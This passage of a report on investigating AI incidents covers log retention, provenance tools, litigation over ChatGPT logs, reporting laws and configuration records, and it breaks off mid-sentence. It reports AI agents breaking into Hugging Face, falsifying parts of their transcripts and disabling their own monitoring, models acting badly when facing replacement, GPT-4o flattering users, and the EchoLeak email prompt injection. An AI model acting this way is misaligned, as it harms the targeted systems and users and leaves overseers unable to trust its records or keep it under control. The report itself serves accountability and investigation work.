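Even with all the inputs saved, someone has to work out which of them mattered. Hou, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *LMLineage*, present a system from Lenovo's security lab that tries to do this automatically. It runs alongside an agent, collects its inputs and outputs, and assigns each output sentence to a source in three steps:

1. In each input document, it looks for the stretch of text that best matches the words of the output sentence. It compares embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, so it can also match paraphrases.
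2. It compares the whole sentence with the best stretch from each document and chooses the document with the highest similarity.
3. It multiplies the confidence already attached to that source, which is 1 for new material, by the similarity. It assigns whatever remains to the model's own knowledge.

For example, if a sentence has a similarity of 0.72 to the user's message, LMLineage labels it 72% user and 28% model. The first percentage is the similarity score and the second is the remainder, so they are not shares of responsibility, and LMLineage does not measure what information was already in the model.

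Hou and colleagues tested LMLineage on only ten Chinese question-and-answer cases. With help from a language model, they labeled the sources of 71 sentences from these cases. They then had three other models answer the same questions and used LMLineage to classify whether each sentence came mainly from the user's prompt, the web or the model itself. It was right for 66% to 79% of sentences, and for 55% to 63% in longer sessions assembled from the same cases. The labels were originally for a fourth model's answers, so it is unclear how well they fit the new ones. Hou and colleagues also report that LMLineage's confidence scores don't indicate which source is correct.

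A separate test on ten short sessions measured whether LMLineage could detect when the agent stopped using a web page. It never flagged the wrong document, but it detected only 30% of the pages the agent had stopped using. In seven of the ten sessions, it had identified the user's question as the source, instead of the page, from the start. An investigator would need to tell these two sources apart to decide whether a user or a website had introduced a false claim.

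Hou and colleagues introduce their system by asking which input sentences "caused" which output sentences, but they test its results only against labels for where the content came from. A sentence can closely resemble a document that had no effect on it. If a customer and a help article both mention a 30-day refund period, an assistant that repeats it might have relied on either, or on its training.

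An instruction can also change behavior without leaving similar words in the output. In the Cincinnati case, the agent's message presenting the tool as the solution probably resembled the forwarded thread, so LMLineage would probably have credited the thread. The guideline to "be resourceful before asking" shares almost no words with that message, so it would have received little or no credit, even if the agent would have waited for permission without it. To find out whether the guideline mattered, the lab would need to ablate both the thread and the guideline.

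## Who gets to see the records: courts, regulators and outside investigators

The Cincinnati lab had the files needed to set up such a test. A person harmed by a commercial chatbot usually has only a copy of the conversation, while the company that runs the model holds everything else. Outsiders can get more by suing, by relying on a law that requires the company to keep or report certain records, or by persuading the company to give them access.

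### ChatGPT's logs in the copyright litigation

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to build AI products. According to *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026), a dozen similar cases went to District Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan in April 2025. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang handles disputes over evidence. The news publishers wanted ChatGPT's output logs, its saved conversations with users, to find out how often it reproduced their articles.

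On May 13, 2025, Wang (2025) ordered OpenAI to keep, and store separately, all output logs that it would otherwise delete from then on. These included conversations that users had asked OpenAI to delete or that privacy laws might require it to delete. Stein left the order in place on June 26. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reported that Stein considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they were infringing copyright. The duty to keep new conversations ended on September 26, 2025, under an agreement that Wang approved in October, but OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside.

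Meanwhile, the two sides argued over a sample of conversations. The publishers first proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion, according to a memorandum by OpenAI (2025). They later asked for 120 million and then accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million, while reserving the right to ask for more. In October 2025, OpenAI proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. Wang instead ordered it to produce all 20 million with identifying details removed, and Stein affirmed the order on January 5, 2026. In March, Wang also ordered OpenAI to produce "the reservoirs of 78 million and 10 million logs" (quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026).

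### The privacy objection and the court's answer

OpenAI called the order for 20 million conversations "one of the largest transfers of private personal information ever ordered" by a federal district court. OpenAI's software removed names, contact details and numeric identifiers, but it would leave in what a user wrote about personal finances or immigration status. The users were not parties to the case and had no chance to object. OpenAI also pointed out that Wang had protected the Times's own chat logs from disclosure.

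The publishers and their expert had estimated that 0.001% to 0.006% of conversations were directly relevant, or 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million. OpenAI argued that the parties could find these with search terms and text matching, and study the rest through metadata without reading them. In a letter that November, OpenAI (2025) compared the order to making Google hand over millions of irrelevant Gmail messages.

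National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) summarizes the court's answer. Wang accepted that users' privacy mattered but found three safeguards sufficient: a sample of 20 million from tens of billions of logs, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order. The order forbids anyone with access to the evidence from disclosing it without permission or using it commercially, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*. Stein agreed, noting that users had given OpenAI their conversations voluntarily and nobody disputed that OpenAI kept them legally. Stein also found no precedent requiring the least burdensome method. Conversations without news content were still relevant because they could support OpenAI's fair use defense.

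Stein's reasoning is stronger for conversations that OpenAI would have kept anyway than for deleted ones that survived only because of Wang's order, since the users who deleted them had tried to withdraw what they had shared.

OpenAI's alternative would have protected more users, but it put the publishers at a disadvantage. As National Law Review notes, when one side controls the search tools and matching rules, the other may be unable to check whether the results are complete or to test a different hypothesis. An investigator tracing a configuration would have the same problem, because if a company searches its logs only for the cause it already suspects, outsiders cannot look for another one.

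### What the logs identify

The publishers asked for "user queries paired with responses to those queries." A log could meet this request without including the model version, the system prompt or the text that ChatGPT retrieved. OpenAI does store some other data with its conversations. It offered the publishers classifier results, and its long-term storage keeps a little searchable metadata, such as the date a conversation began.

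But OpenAI also told the publishers that it had no documentation explaining all the fields in its logs and none about its classifiers, according to a July 2026 motion (News Plaintiffs, 2026). None of this shows that the logs identify the weights or the system prompt. Even if one field contains a model name, someone would still have to find out whether it records the model the user selected or the one that answered.

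The date of a conversation would often not fill this gap. The request for 120 million logs covered December 2022 to November 2024, when OpenAI introduced GPT-4 and GPT-4o and free and paying users often had different models. That period ended five months before the update that made GPT-4o flatter its users, so the requested logs cannot help explain that incident.

The evidence is also harder to interpret because OpenAI at some point began using a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected books and articles. The 88 million additional logs date from before the filter, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). In October 2026, OpenAI told the court that its expert had found 24 verbatim reproductions in the sample of 20 million conversations, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion*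 (2026). That is about one per 830,000 conversations. If the sample includes conversations from after the filter was introduced, this rate partly reflects how well the filter worked, and the model alone might have reproduced articles more often.

The dispute also depends on retrieved content. OpenAI argues that the publishers confuse what its models learned in training with ChatGPT's web browsing, which fetches current articles. An investigator needs the text that was in the model's input to tell which one produced a particular passage. If the article was there, ChatGPT could have copied it directly; otherwise, the model probably learned the passage in training.

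The publishers say the sample is particularly poor evidence on this point. In their motion, they allege that OpenAI deleted more than a million of the conversations they had selected and replaced them with others, and that it replaced another 731,402 because of a processing error. They put the total at 10% of the sample and say the replacements left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had retrieved text from the web. They also say redactions hid their names and web domains, which could link a response to its source.

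The first version of the sample had 19 billion redactions, more than a thousand per conversation by Wang's estimate. Wang called it "unusable" at a hearing in January 2026. OpenAI produced a version with fewer redactions a week later, which left one week before the deadline for gathering evidence.

The publishers asked the court to penalize OpenAI for "discovery misconduct," O'Brien and Noveck reported in *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026). Among other things, they wanted Wang and Stein to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample. They argued that OpenAI had claimed it could not readily search its logs when it had already built tools to do so and had assembled 78 million de-identified conversations by June 2023. OpenAI answered in August that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history" and that it had spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars producing evidence,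 according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026). The publishers' claims are one side's allegations, but Wang had said in February that there was an "ongoing issue" about whether OpenAI had complied with the preservation order. OpenAI was still relying on the sample in October.

According to the motion, OpenAI keeps logs in a searchable form for 30 days, then deletes them or compresses them for long-term storage. It has to decompress a stored conversation before it can search the text. A person who wants OpenAI to keep the records of a particular response should therefore ask within a month.

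### The Raine family's claim about the Model Spec

The copyright plaintiffs need many conversations, whereas Adam Raine's family already has his important conversations with ChatGPT and needs to know which configuration produced its answers. Adam, who was 16, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, after months of talking with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI in a California court that August.

Their amended complaint of October 2025 alleges that OpenAI weakened its written rules twice before Adam's death. According to the family, ChatGPT's earlier guidelines required it to refuse to discuss self-harm, but the first edition of the Model Spec, from May 2024, required it to stay in the conversation. The edition of February 12, 2025 removed suicide from the list of prohibited content and required the model to take care in risky situations. The family says Adam's use of ChatGPT rose sharply after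 that.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. In its November 2025 reply, it argued that he had suicidal thoughts before he began using ChatGPT, that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he violated its terms of use by getting around its safeguards.

Anyone can compare the published editions of the Spec to see how the wording changed, although OpenAI's public archive omits the first one. The wording alone does not show that a change affected Adam's conversations. A rule in the Spec affects a model mainly through training, and training can fail to follow it, as GPT-4o's flattery showed. The rise in Adam's use is also weak evidence about the effect of the February edition, because OpenAI updated GPT-4o in March and his own condition may have been getting worse. The flattering version that OpenAI withdrew cannot have contributed, since its rollout began 13 days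 after his death.

OpenAI's internal records could test the family's claim much more directly:

- **Training records.** These would show which edition or draft of the Spec OpenAI used for each version of GPT-4o, and how it told people or models to grade conversations about self-harm.
- **Test results.** If OpenAI tested versions from before and after each change on the same conversations about self-harm, the results would show whether the model's behavior had changed with the rules.
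- **Records of Adam's responses.** For each one, the most useful would be the weights, the system prompt and any saved memory in the input.
- **Classifier results.** The family alleges that OpenAI's own moderation system flagged hundreds of Adam's messages. The records should show what the software did next.

The training records matter most for the claim about the Spec. If OpenAI trained the model that Adam used in early 2025 entirely under the 2024 edition, the February change could not have affected its weights, though the 2024 change still could have. If OpenAI rewrote its grading instructions to match the February edition and then released new weights, the family's explanation becomes much more plausible.

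### Duties to log and report

A lawsuit usually begins after the damage, when the company may already have deleted the relevant records. The European Union's AI Act tries to prevent this by requiring companies to keep logs from the start for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a place at a school. Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically, and both the provider and the company using the system must keep the logs they control for at least six months.

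The Act requires these logs to make it possible to identify situations in which the system may pose a risk or undergo a substantial modification, and to monitor how the system operates. It does not explicitly require them to contain prompts or tool definitions. Article 12 lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd, and these include the input that led to a match.

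A regulator could argue that logs cannot identify a substantial modification unless they show which prompt and tools were active. A company could answer that its logs show when the system ran and what it decided, and that its technical documentation covers the rest. That documentation must describe software versions and relevant changes, and the provider must keep it for ten years, so an investigator might be able to match the time in a log to a documented version. But Claude Code's problems showed that the time alone is often not enough when users have different settings and receive changes on different days.

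Most of the systems in this report's earlier cases would probably not count as high-risk, because they were general chatbots and coding tools. Under a second set of duties, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the EU's AI Office. This duty began to apply on August 2, 2025, less than a month after Grok's posts about Hitler. A voluntary code of practice for these developers also includes a root cause analysis, which covers the inputs that contributed to the harmful output.

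California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

| | EU: high-risk systems | EU: most capable general-purpose models | California: SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs of individual uses | Automatic logs, kept for at least six months | Not specified | Not specified |
| Deadline for reporting | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for the most widespread cases or disruption of critical infrastructure | Without undue delay | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
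| Limit on altering the system | Yes, until the provider has told the authorities | Not specified | Not specified |

The rule that best fits an investigator's needs limits how a provider may alter an AI system after a serious incident. Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to investigate the incident. During that investigation, the provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. For example, a company that wanted to delete lines from a prompt one by one to find the one responsible would have to tell the authorities before changing the only copy.

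The rule should not stop a company from ending the harm quickly, because the same article requires corrective action. But the rule only requires the company to inform the authorities, who might not know which components to ask it to save. The company can avoid this problem by saving a complete copy of the configuration and experimenting on another copy.

The date of an incident determines whether the EU's logging duties apply. Under the AI Act's original timetable, they apply to the main list of high-risk uses from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the start to as late as December 2, 2027 for those uses, and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. A lawyer seeking logs from a high-risk system needs to check which timetable was in force on the day of the incident.

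SB 53 requires less information. The developer must give the date of the incident, explain why it qualifies, describe it briefly and say whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. The developer does not have to identify the prompt, tools or settings. The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. It covers, for example, a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, and a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. Grok's posts, GPT-4o's flattery and Claude Code's decline would almost certainly not have qualified. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, so a researcher or victim may never see them.

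### Three investigators at OpenAI

Companies can also voluntarily give outside investigators access to their records. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, then proposed that AI companies record incidents in which agents misbehave and investigate the worst ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead these investigations or at least review them closely. Investigators would try to establish which safeguards were active, how the agents reasoned, and whether particular training runs had encouraged the behavior. METR expected a full investigation to take weeks or months.

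OpenAI agreed to a smaller inquiry on July 29. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the inquiry's terms in unusual detail. Two investigators came from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and took no payment for the assessment.

OpenAI limited the inquiry to the period from June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the data came from July 7 or later. The inquiry did not cover related events in training since May, a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, or the company's safeguards, internal investigation and planned remedies. The parties agreed on seven questions, including which models had taken part and what instructions they had received. OpenAI added the seventh, which asked whether the design of the test had contributed to the behavior.

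| Access that METR proposed | Access in the August inquiry |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved | No access to the main model; GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also involved, available for analyzing data |
| Complete transcripts or test environments | About 1,300 transcripts, many missing small parts |
| Interviews with staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
| Search the training data for similar incidents | Out of scope |
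| Remove parts of the training data and measure the effect | Out of scope |

The investigators' access improved during the inquiry. OpenAI had originally planned a two-day visit, and the investigators began with about 285 transcripts that its staff had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. This selection could easily miss agents that had behaved differently. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice, and on the third visit it gave them 1,196 transcripts selected by a broader search, some of which they already had. The investigators estimated that the combined set covered more than 90% of the relevant activity, and they substantially revised their report.

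The outside investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to request each dataset. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators noticed no sign of redaction, but this is weaker assurance than copying the transcripts directly from the source. The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate when each action happened. The investigators found that agents had falsified small parts of some transcripts, which is one reason to keep logs in a form that reveals tampering.

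OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except the general scope and terms of the inquiry. The report opens with a statement by the investigators that, except where they noted it, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions. One of the redactions they noted concerned how OpenAI had trained and used the main model, which is part of what a reader would need to know to judge where the behavior came from.

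The inquiry learned much more about which models and settings were active than about which of them caused the agents' behavior. It found that an unreleased research model accounted for about 95% of the agents involved and GPT-5.6 Sol for nearly all the rest, and that OpenAI had deliberately switched off Sol's cybersecurity classifiers for the test. The investigators had no access to the research model, so they could not change one part of the configuration and see whether the agents behaved better. OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not use the model either.

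To read so much material in six days, the investigators relied heavily on Sol, using about $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI. This also weakened the analysis, because they caught Sol making errors and could not rule out that it had misled them about the conduct of other agents, including copies of itself. More time or another company's model would have made the findings easier to trust.

### Preserved weights and missing harnesses

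If a company deletes a retired model's weights, later investigators cannot test the model. In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of every model it has released publicly for at least as long as the company exists. The commitment also covers models put into significant internal use from then on. Anthropic's constitution for Claude mentions an exception for extreme cases, such as a legal requirement.

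Anthropic gave several reasons for this. Retiring a model has downsides for users and researchers, and some Claude models had acted badly in tests when they faced replacement. The company also thought that models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally. Investigators could benefit too, because a case from 2026 may not reach a court for years.

However, the weights are only one part of the configuration. To reconstruct a Claude Code session from March 30, 2026, an investigator with the preserved weights of Opus 4.6 would also need the effort level, the system prompt, the user's files, the conversation so far and the version of Claude Code that had the reasoning bug. With a corrected version, the model would still have its earlier reasoning, and the fault would not appear. Similarly, Grok's preserved weights would be little help in reconstructing the July 2025 incident unless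 xAI had also kept the eleven lines that its software added.

Anthropic's promise covers its models but not the software around them, so an old request router or safety classifier could disappear while the weights survive. The promise also doesn't give access to the stored weights to outsiders, who would still need Anthropic's consent or an order from a court or regulator.

Other developers' public notices are less useful for this purpose. OpenAI and Google publish the dates on which they will withdraw models from their APIs, but customers cannot tell from these dates whether the companies will keep the weights. Because OpenAI updates models without renaming them, if it promised to preserve "GPT-4o", it would also have to specify whether that included the version it withdrew in April 2025.

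xAI took a different approach in August 2025, when it published the weights of Grok 2.5. Anyone who downloaded them can keep a copy without depending on the company. But Grok 2.5 was an older model than the Grok 3 and Grok 4 that xAI was offering during that year's incidents.

Companies would need to save the system prompts, tool definitions and software versions along with the weights. Most of these contain nothing about individual users, so keeping them for years should raise far fewer privacy objections than keeping conversations. Saved memory and retrieved files are a harder case, because they can be as private as the messages and may also have caused the response.

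## Recording what was active for each request

Makers of cars, medicines and computer systems have long used configuration management to track parts that different teams revise at different times. The practice also works for prompts, tool definitions and models. But an AI system assembles a new configuration for each request, so it needs much more frequent records than a car or a spacecraft does.

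### The four functions of configuration management

NASA's *Software Configuration Management Guidebook* (1995) divides configuration management into identification, control, status accounting and authentication (usually through audits). The US government standard NIST SP 800-128, *Guide for Security-Focused Configuration Management of Information Systems* (Johnson, Dempsey and colleagues, 2011), organizes similar work into four phases: planning, identifying and implementing configurations, controlling changes, and monitoring.

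*Identification* means deciding which parts to track separately, then naming and describing each one. Engineers call such a part a configuration item. NASA suggests making something a separate item if, for example, it is likely to change often or connects to software from another organization. For the invented refund assistant, the system prompt meets the first test and the delivery firm's tracking tool meets the second. Each item also needs a unique name. The name "GPT-4o" was not unique in April 2025, when it referred to two sets of weights in the same week.

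*Control* means deciding on proposed changes and carrying out the approved ones. At NASA, each change request gets a tracking number and a class that depends on its effects. The customer usually has to approve changes to the system's requirements, while a component's own managers can approve changes to its internal design. In the same way, the shop could decide who approves a prompt edit by its effects rather than its length. Any editor could correct a typo, but a manager would have to approve "settle complaints generously," because that line affects who receives money.

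*Status accounting* means tracking how far each change has progressed and what the software currently contains. This function is the most useful to an investigator because a change can reach users long after approval. When Anthropic restored high effort in Claude Code, some customers got it on April 7 and others about two weeks later. A log with only the first date would give the wrong setting for many sessions.

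*Audits* can be functional, checking that the software does what the requirements say, or physical, checking that it contains all the required parts. OpenAI's tests before the April 2025 update were a kind of functional audit, but they did not check for sycophancy. A physical audit of Grok's complete input in July 2025 could have found the eleven old instructions if it had looked for unwanted text as well as missing parts.

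The table applies the four functions to the shop.

| Function | System prompt | Tool definitions | Model version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | Revision number and content hash | Hash of each definition and the server that supplied it | Dated snapshot ID instead of an alias |
| Control | A named owner approves each edit | The harness blocks a changed definition until someone approves it | The shop tests a new snapshot before switching |
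| Status accounting | When each server began using a revision, and for which users | Which definitions the harness loaded, and when | Which snapshot answered each request |
| Audit | Compare the text sent with the approved text, and test the assistant's answers | Compare the loaded definitions with the approved ones, and repeat test calls | Compare the ID in the response with the approved ID, and repeat a fixed set of questions |

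The shop has less control over the last two columns. It can refuse a new tool definition or stay with an old snapshot until the developer retires it. But it can't approve or reject changes to the developer's request router or safety classifiers, and it may never learn about them.

### Baselines and drift

A baseline is an approved version that serves as the reference for later changes. Drift is a difference between the baseline and the running configuration. Johnson and colleagues specify that an organization must formally review a baseline and may change it only through change control procedures. They warn that approving a secure configuration and controlling changes to it are usually not enough to keep a system secure. Organizations also have to monitor the running system for unauthorized changes and undocumented components.

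A repository of approved prompts contains baselines, so it shows what the company meant to run. Several things can go wrong between the repository and the model:

- A server may still be using the previous revision.
- A feature flag may give the new revision to only a tenth of users.
- An engineer may have edited the live prompt in an emergency without updating the repository.
- Other code may add text to the prompt after loading it, as it did to Grok's.

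Even without drift, an investigator may not be able to tell from a repository which configuration handled a given request. The shop had approved both revision 41 and revision 42 of its prompt, so only a record of the individual requests could show which revision each customer got.

Periodic checks don't fully solve this either. If the shop's software compares the live prompt with the baseline once an hour, it has a one in three chance of catching an unauthorized change that starts at a random time and lasts 20 minutes. An hourly check of Grok's complete input would have caught the July change, which was live for about 16 hours. But it would have shown only that the input no longer matched the baseline, and investigators would still have had to work out which replies the change affected.

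The record must name the person or program that made each change, because AI agents can change settings too. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reported that two agents at OpenAI did so.

### Which records test which causes

Ezell and colleagues decide what to record by starting with the possible causes of an incident and asking what information would test each one. They borrow this approach from fields such as aviation, where investigators trace accidents from individual errors back to the decisions of organizations.

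Ezell and colleagues define *system* causes as features of the agent that stay the same from one use to the next, including the training data and methods, the system prompt and the harness. *Contextual* causes depend on the task, such as vague instructions, a broken tool or a web page with false information. *Cognitive* causes are errors in how the agent handled the task, such as overlooking or misunderstanding something, making a bad choice, or carrying out a good choice badly. They use "cognitive" only to classify observable errors and do not assume that agents think like people.

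One failure can have system, contextual, and cognitive causes. In 2025, researchers discovered a vulnerability called EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office software. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal private information. The harness neither filtered the email nor blocked the harmful output, which was a system cause, and the email itself was a contextual cause. The cognitive cause is less certain, because the model may have mistaken the hidden instructions for the user's request or recognized them as malicious and followed them anyway.

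The public reports on EchoLeak don't contain enough information to decide. Ezell and colleagues would want the email as the model received it, the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning and output, and a log of changes to Microsoft's defenses. The table lists the kinds of information they consider useful for each type of cause.

| Information | System | Contextual | Cognitive |
|---|---|---|---|
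| System prompts, harness logs, system documentation and change logs | Yes | No | No |
| User prompts, outside information, details of the tools | No | Yes | No |
| The model's reasoning, responses and actions; times and identifiers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Settings such as temperature; access to the model (both mainly for reconstructing the incident) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Some of the "No" entries are too strict. Ezell and colleagues themselves list a conflict between the system prompt and the user's prompt as a contextual cause, and wrongly giving priority to the user's prompt as a cognitive one. An investigator can't check for either without reading the system prompt, and can't tell whether an agent overlooked a warning on a web page without knowing the page was in its input. It is safer to save the complete input and decide later which causes it helps to test.

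Ezell and colleagues then separate what belongs in an incident report from what the company should keep for investigators. The report should give the exact model and system version, settings such as temperature and random seed, and the tools involved, with their versions. It can also include redacted logs and links to archived copies of public documentation from the time of the incident.

The company should keep the more sensitive material and provide it on request. This includes the complete inputs and outputs of the model and of each part of the harness, with times and anonymized user IDs. The company should also keep a log of changes to the training and the harness, and details of each tool's state before, during and after the agent used it, such as what was in a shopping agent's cart. In severe cases, investigators might also need access to the same model in the same software environment.

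This division can keep people outside the company from seeing part of the configuration. A report on customer A's refund would identify the model snapshot, but the shop could withhold the prompt as sensitive, so readers would not learn about the line on generosity. If the report also included a hash of each withheld component, investigators could later confirm that the text the shop gave them was the text it had withheld.

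Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for a set period and extending it if an investigation begins. They recommend longer periods for riskier uses, such as agents that give financial advice or make purchases. Their main example relies on public information about EchoLeak, so it doesn't show how well the framework works when investigators have complete logs. They acknowledge that adoption by companies would be largely voluntary.

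### The Agent Execution Record

Ezell and colleagues consider the model's reasoning one of the few items useful for all three types of cause. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) proposes that agents record their reasoning in a fixed format as they work. For each step, its Agent Execution Record has fields for why the agent took an action (intent), what it concluded from the result (observation) and how this affected its plan (inference).

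One example is an agent at a technology company that investigates why users can't connect to a database. The agent first rules out a problem with the database's network address. It then checks three machines for listeners, the programs that accept connections, and finds that the third has none running, so it writes a new plan and examines that machine, where it discovers that the system ran out of memory.

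Some agent frameworks already save a checkpoint, a copy of the agent's state, after every step. Vispute and Kadam define the saved state and the reasoning at step *k* as

S(*k*) = (messages, framework values, tool calls and results)

R(*k*) = (intent, observation, inference, version of the plan)

They argue that investigators cannot in general recover R from S, for three reasons:

- **The same action can have different reasons.** One agent might check the listeners because it is working through every layer of the system, and another because it noticed a code in the error message. Both make the same tool call and get the same result.
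- **A result doesn't include its interpretation.** The tool reports that the third machine has no listener. The agent still has to conclude that this explains the failed connections.
- **The agent may not explain what it will do next.** If it does, the wording can vary with the model, the prompt and the random sampling.

The first point is strong, because if two runs had different reasons but left identical saved states, no analysis of those states can distinguish the reasons. However, the argument is narrower than it may seem, since the saved messages include everything the model wrote, including any explanation it gave. Vispute and Kadam accept that software can extract these explanations, but consider the results too unreliable and inconsistent to compare across thousands of runs.

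Their own record doesn't reveal the real reasons either. The agent fills in the fields, and they acknowledge that it may write a plausible story that doesn't match how it reached its decision. The record preserves what the agent wrote at the time, which is better evidence than the answers the Cincinnati lab got by questioning its agent afterward. But the agent needs extra instructions to fill in the fields, and those instructions are part of its effective configuration, so turning on the record could change the behavior it is meant to document.

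Vispute and Kadam have a better way to check the agent's actions. Separate programs log its tool calls, commands and file changes where the agent can't edit the logs. Another program compares these logs with the agent's own record, looks for missing or invented actions, and calculates a score from 0 to 1. In their example, an agent reported searching the Montreal region when its request named Ashburn. The independent log would expose this mistake regardless of what the agent wrote about its reasons.

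Each record begins with the versions of the agent, model and prompt, the IDs of any retrieved passages, and the chain of people or systems that authorized the work. In the published example, the prompt appears as "rca-prompt-v7.2" with no content hash. If someone edited that prompt without renaming it, the record would not show the change.

The records allow three kinds of replay. *Narrate* displays the saved steps without running anything. *Mock* runs a different model or prompt on the recorded tool results and compares the conclusions. *Live* reruns the original plan on the real systems, which may have changed since. Mock replay would be the most useful for testing a suspected line in a prompt, but a new version of the agent may make a tool call that the original never made, so there would be no recorded result for it.

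Vispute and Kadam drew on an early deployment with a real fault-finding agent but published no results from it. Their planned tests include replaying 50 incidents with a different prompt and asking experts to rate 50 randomly chosen steps. Their only storage figures come from a simplified ten-step case, in which the record took about 25 to 130 kilobytes and the checkpoints took 560 kilobytes.

By default, their software keeps up to 50 records and deletes them after 14 days unless someone marks them for keeping. Fourteen days is too short for investigations. Anthropic needed 15 days to fix the bug that discarded Claude's reasoning, so records from the first day would already have been deleted.

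### What OpenTelemetry records by default

Many companies log their software's activity through OpenTelemetry, an open standard that lets tools from different vendors read the same records. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers calls to AI models. A span is the record of one operation, such as a call to a model or the use of a tool. The table shows how the spring 2026 version treats the fields that matter most to an investigator.

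| Status | Fields |
|---|---|
| Required for a model call | Type of operation, provider |
| Required where available or applicable | Requested model, conversation ID, random seed |
| Recommended | Model that responded, response ID, temperature, token counts; name and description of a tool the agent used |
| Optional | System instructions, input and output messages, all available tool definitions, tool arguments and results, search queries, retrieved documents |

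Separate fields for the requested and responding models would let an investigator find requests to Fable 5 that Opus 4.8 had answered, provided both fields were filled in and the developer's API reported the switch.

The default record is much less useful for the other incidents. The instructions that xAI blamed for Grok's behavior and the length limit in Claude Code would be in optional fields. Reasoning effort, the first setting that Anthropic changed in Claude Code, has no field in OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, the later list.

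OpenTelemetry recommends recording a tool's description when the agent uses that tool. But a poisoned description can influence a model that never calls the tool, and then only the optional list of all available tool definitions would contain it. The optional field for retrieved documents should contain each document's ID and relevance score, which don't show what text the document contained at the time.

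OpenTelemetry advises against recording instructions, inputs and outputs by default because they can be large and sensitive. For systems in regular use that handle sensitive or large amounts of data, it recommends storing the content separately and logging a reference to it. This is a good design for investigations because the company can limit who reads the content while letting more of its engineers use the logs. But the spring version listed a common format for those references as still to be written. The later list includes an agent version and a prompt name, but no prompt version or content hash.

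These details may change. OpenTelemetry has moved the AI conventions to a separate repository, which still had no official release on August 21, 2026, according to the software vendor TrueFoundry. In the meantime, companies can add their own fields.

### A sample record for customer A

The invented shop could combine these ideas in one record for each request. The log would contain short entries, and a separate store would hold each component once, filed under its hash. The shop might save the following for customer A's request. The hashes are invented and shortened to four characters.

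| Field | Entry in the log | Full content in the store |
|---|---|---|
| Request | R-58213, June 3, 14:02:17 UTC | None |
| Model | Requested: snapshot 3; responded: snapshot 3; response ID 7710 | None (the developer has the weights) |
| Harness | Version 5.1; prompt test, group B | Code for version 5.1 |
| System prompt | Revision 42, hash 7c1e | Template with the line about generosity |
| Latest prompt change | Written by editor 12, approved by manager 3, live from 13:10 | Change request and test results |
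| Tool definitions | a90b, 33d7, e412 | Order lookup, refund, parcel tracking |
| Retrieved text | Query b81f; first result d05f | "Refund for split boots"; old article giving 60 days |
| Saved memory | 6b28, written March 14 | "Received an exception in March" |
| Messages and tool results | 0f9a, c3c4 | Customer's complaint; order lookup timed out |
| Settings | Temperature 1.0, reasoning effort high | None |
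| Developer's router and classifiers | Unknown | None |
| Complete input sent | 91be | Rebuilt from the components |

The last hash checks all the others. The harness computes it immediately before sending the request, after all the shop's other code has run. An investigator can reassemble the stored components in the same order and hash the result. If that hash differs from the last one, the input contained something that wasn't recorded. With a record like this, the first Grok reply after the July update would have produced a mismatch. A mismatch alone doesn't show what the extra text was, so the harness could also run the comparison itself and save the complete input whenever the hashes differ.

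The settings entry records actual values because the word "default" would be ambiguous. Claude Code's default effort level changed twice in two months, so if the log said only "default", the investigator would have to search old release notes to find the level.

The shop should write "unknown" for the router and classifiers instead of leaving the entry out, so that nobody later assumes they had no effect. It also can't record text that the developer adds after receiving the request, such as Anthropic's standard wording for tools. The developer would need to keep its own record of these parts, which an investigator could match to the shop's record using the response ID.

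### Cost, privacy and trade secrets

Copying every prompt into every log entry would use a lot of storage. The rebuilt Claude prompt that Pulipaka and colleagues worked with had about 252,000 characters. At one byte per character, a million log entries with complete copies would take

252,000 bytes × 1,000,000 = 252 gigabytes.

SHA-256, a common method of hashing, produces a value of 32 bytes. A million entries with only the hash would take

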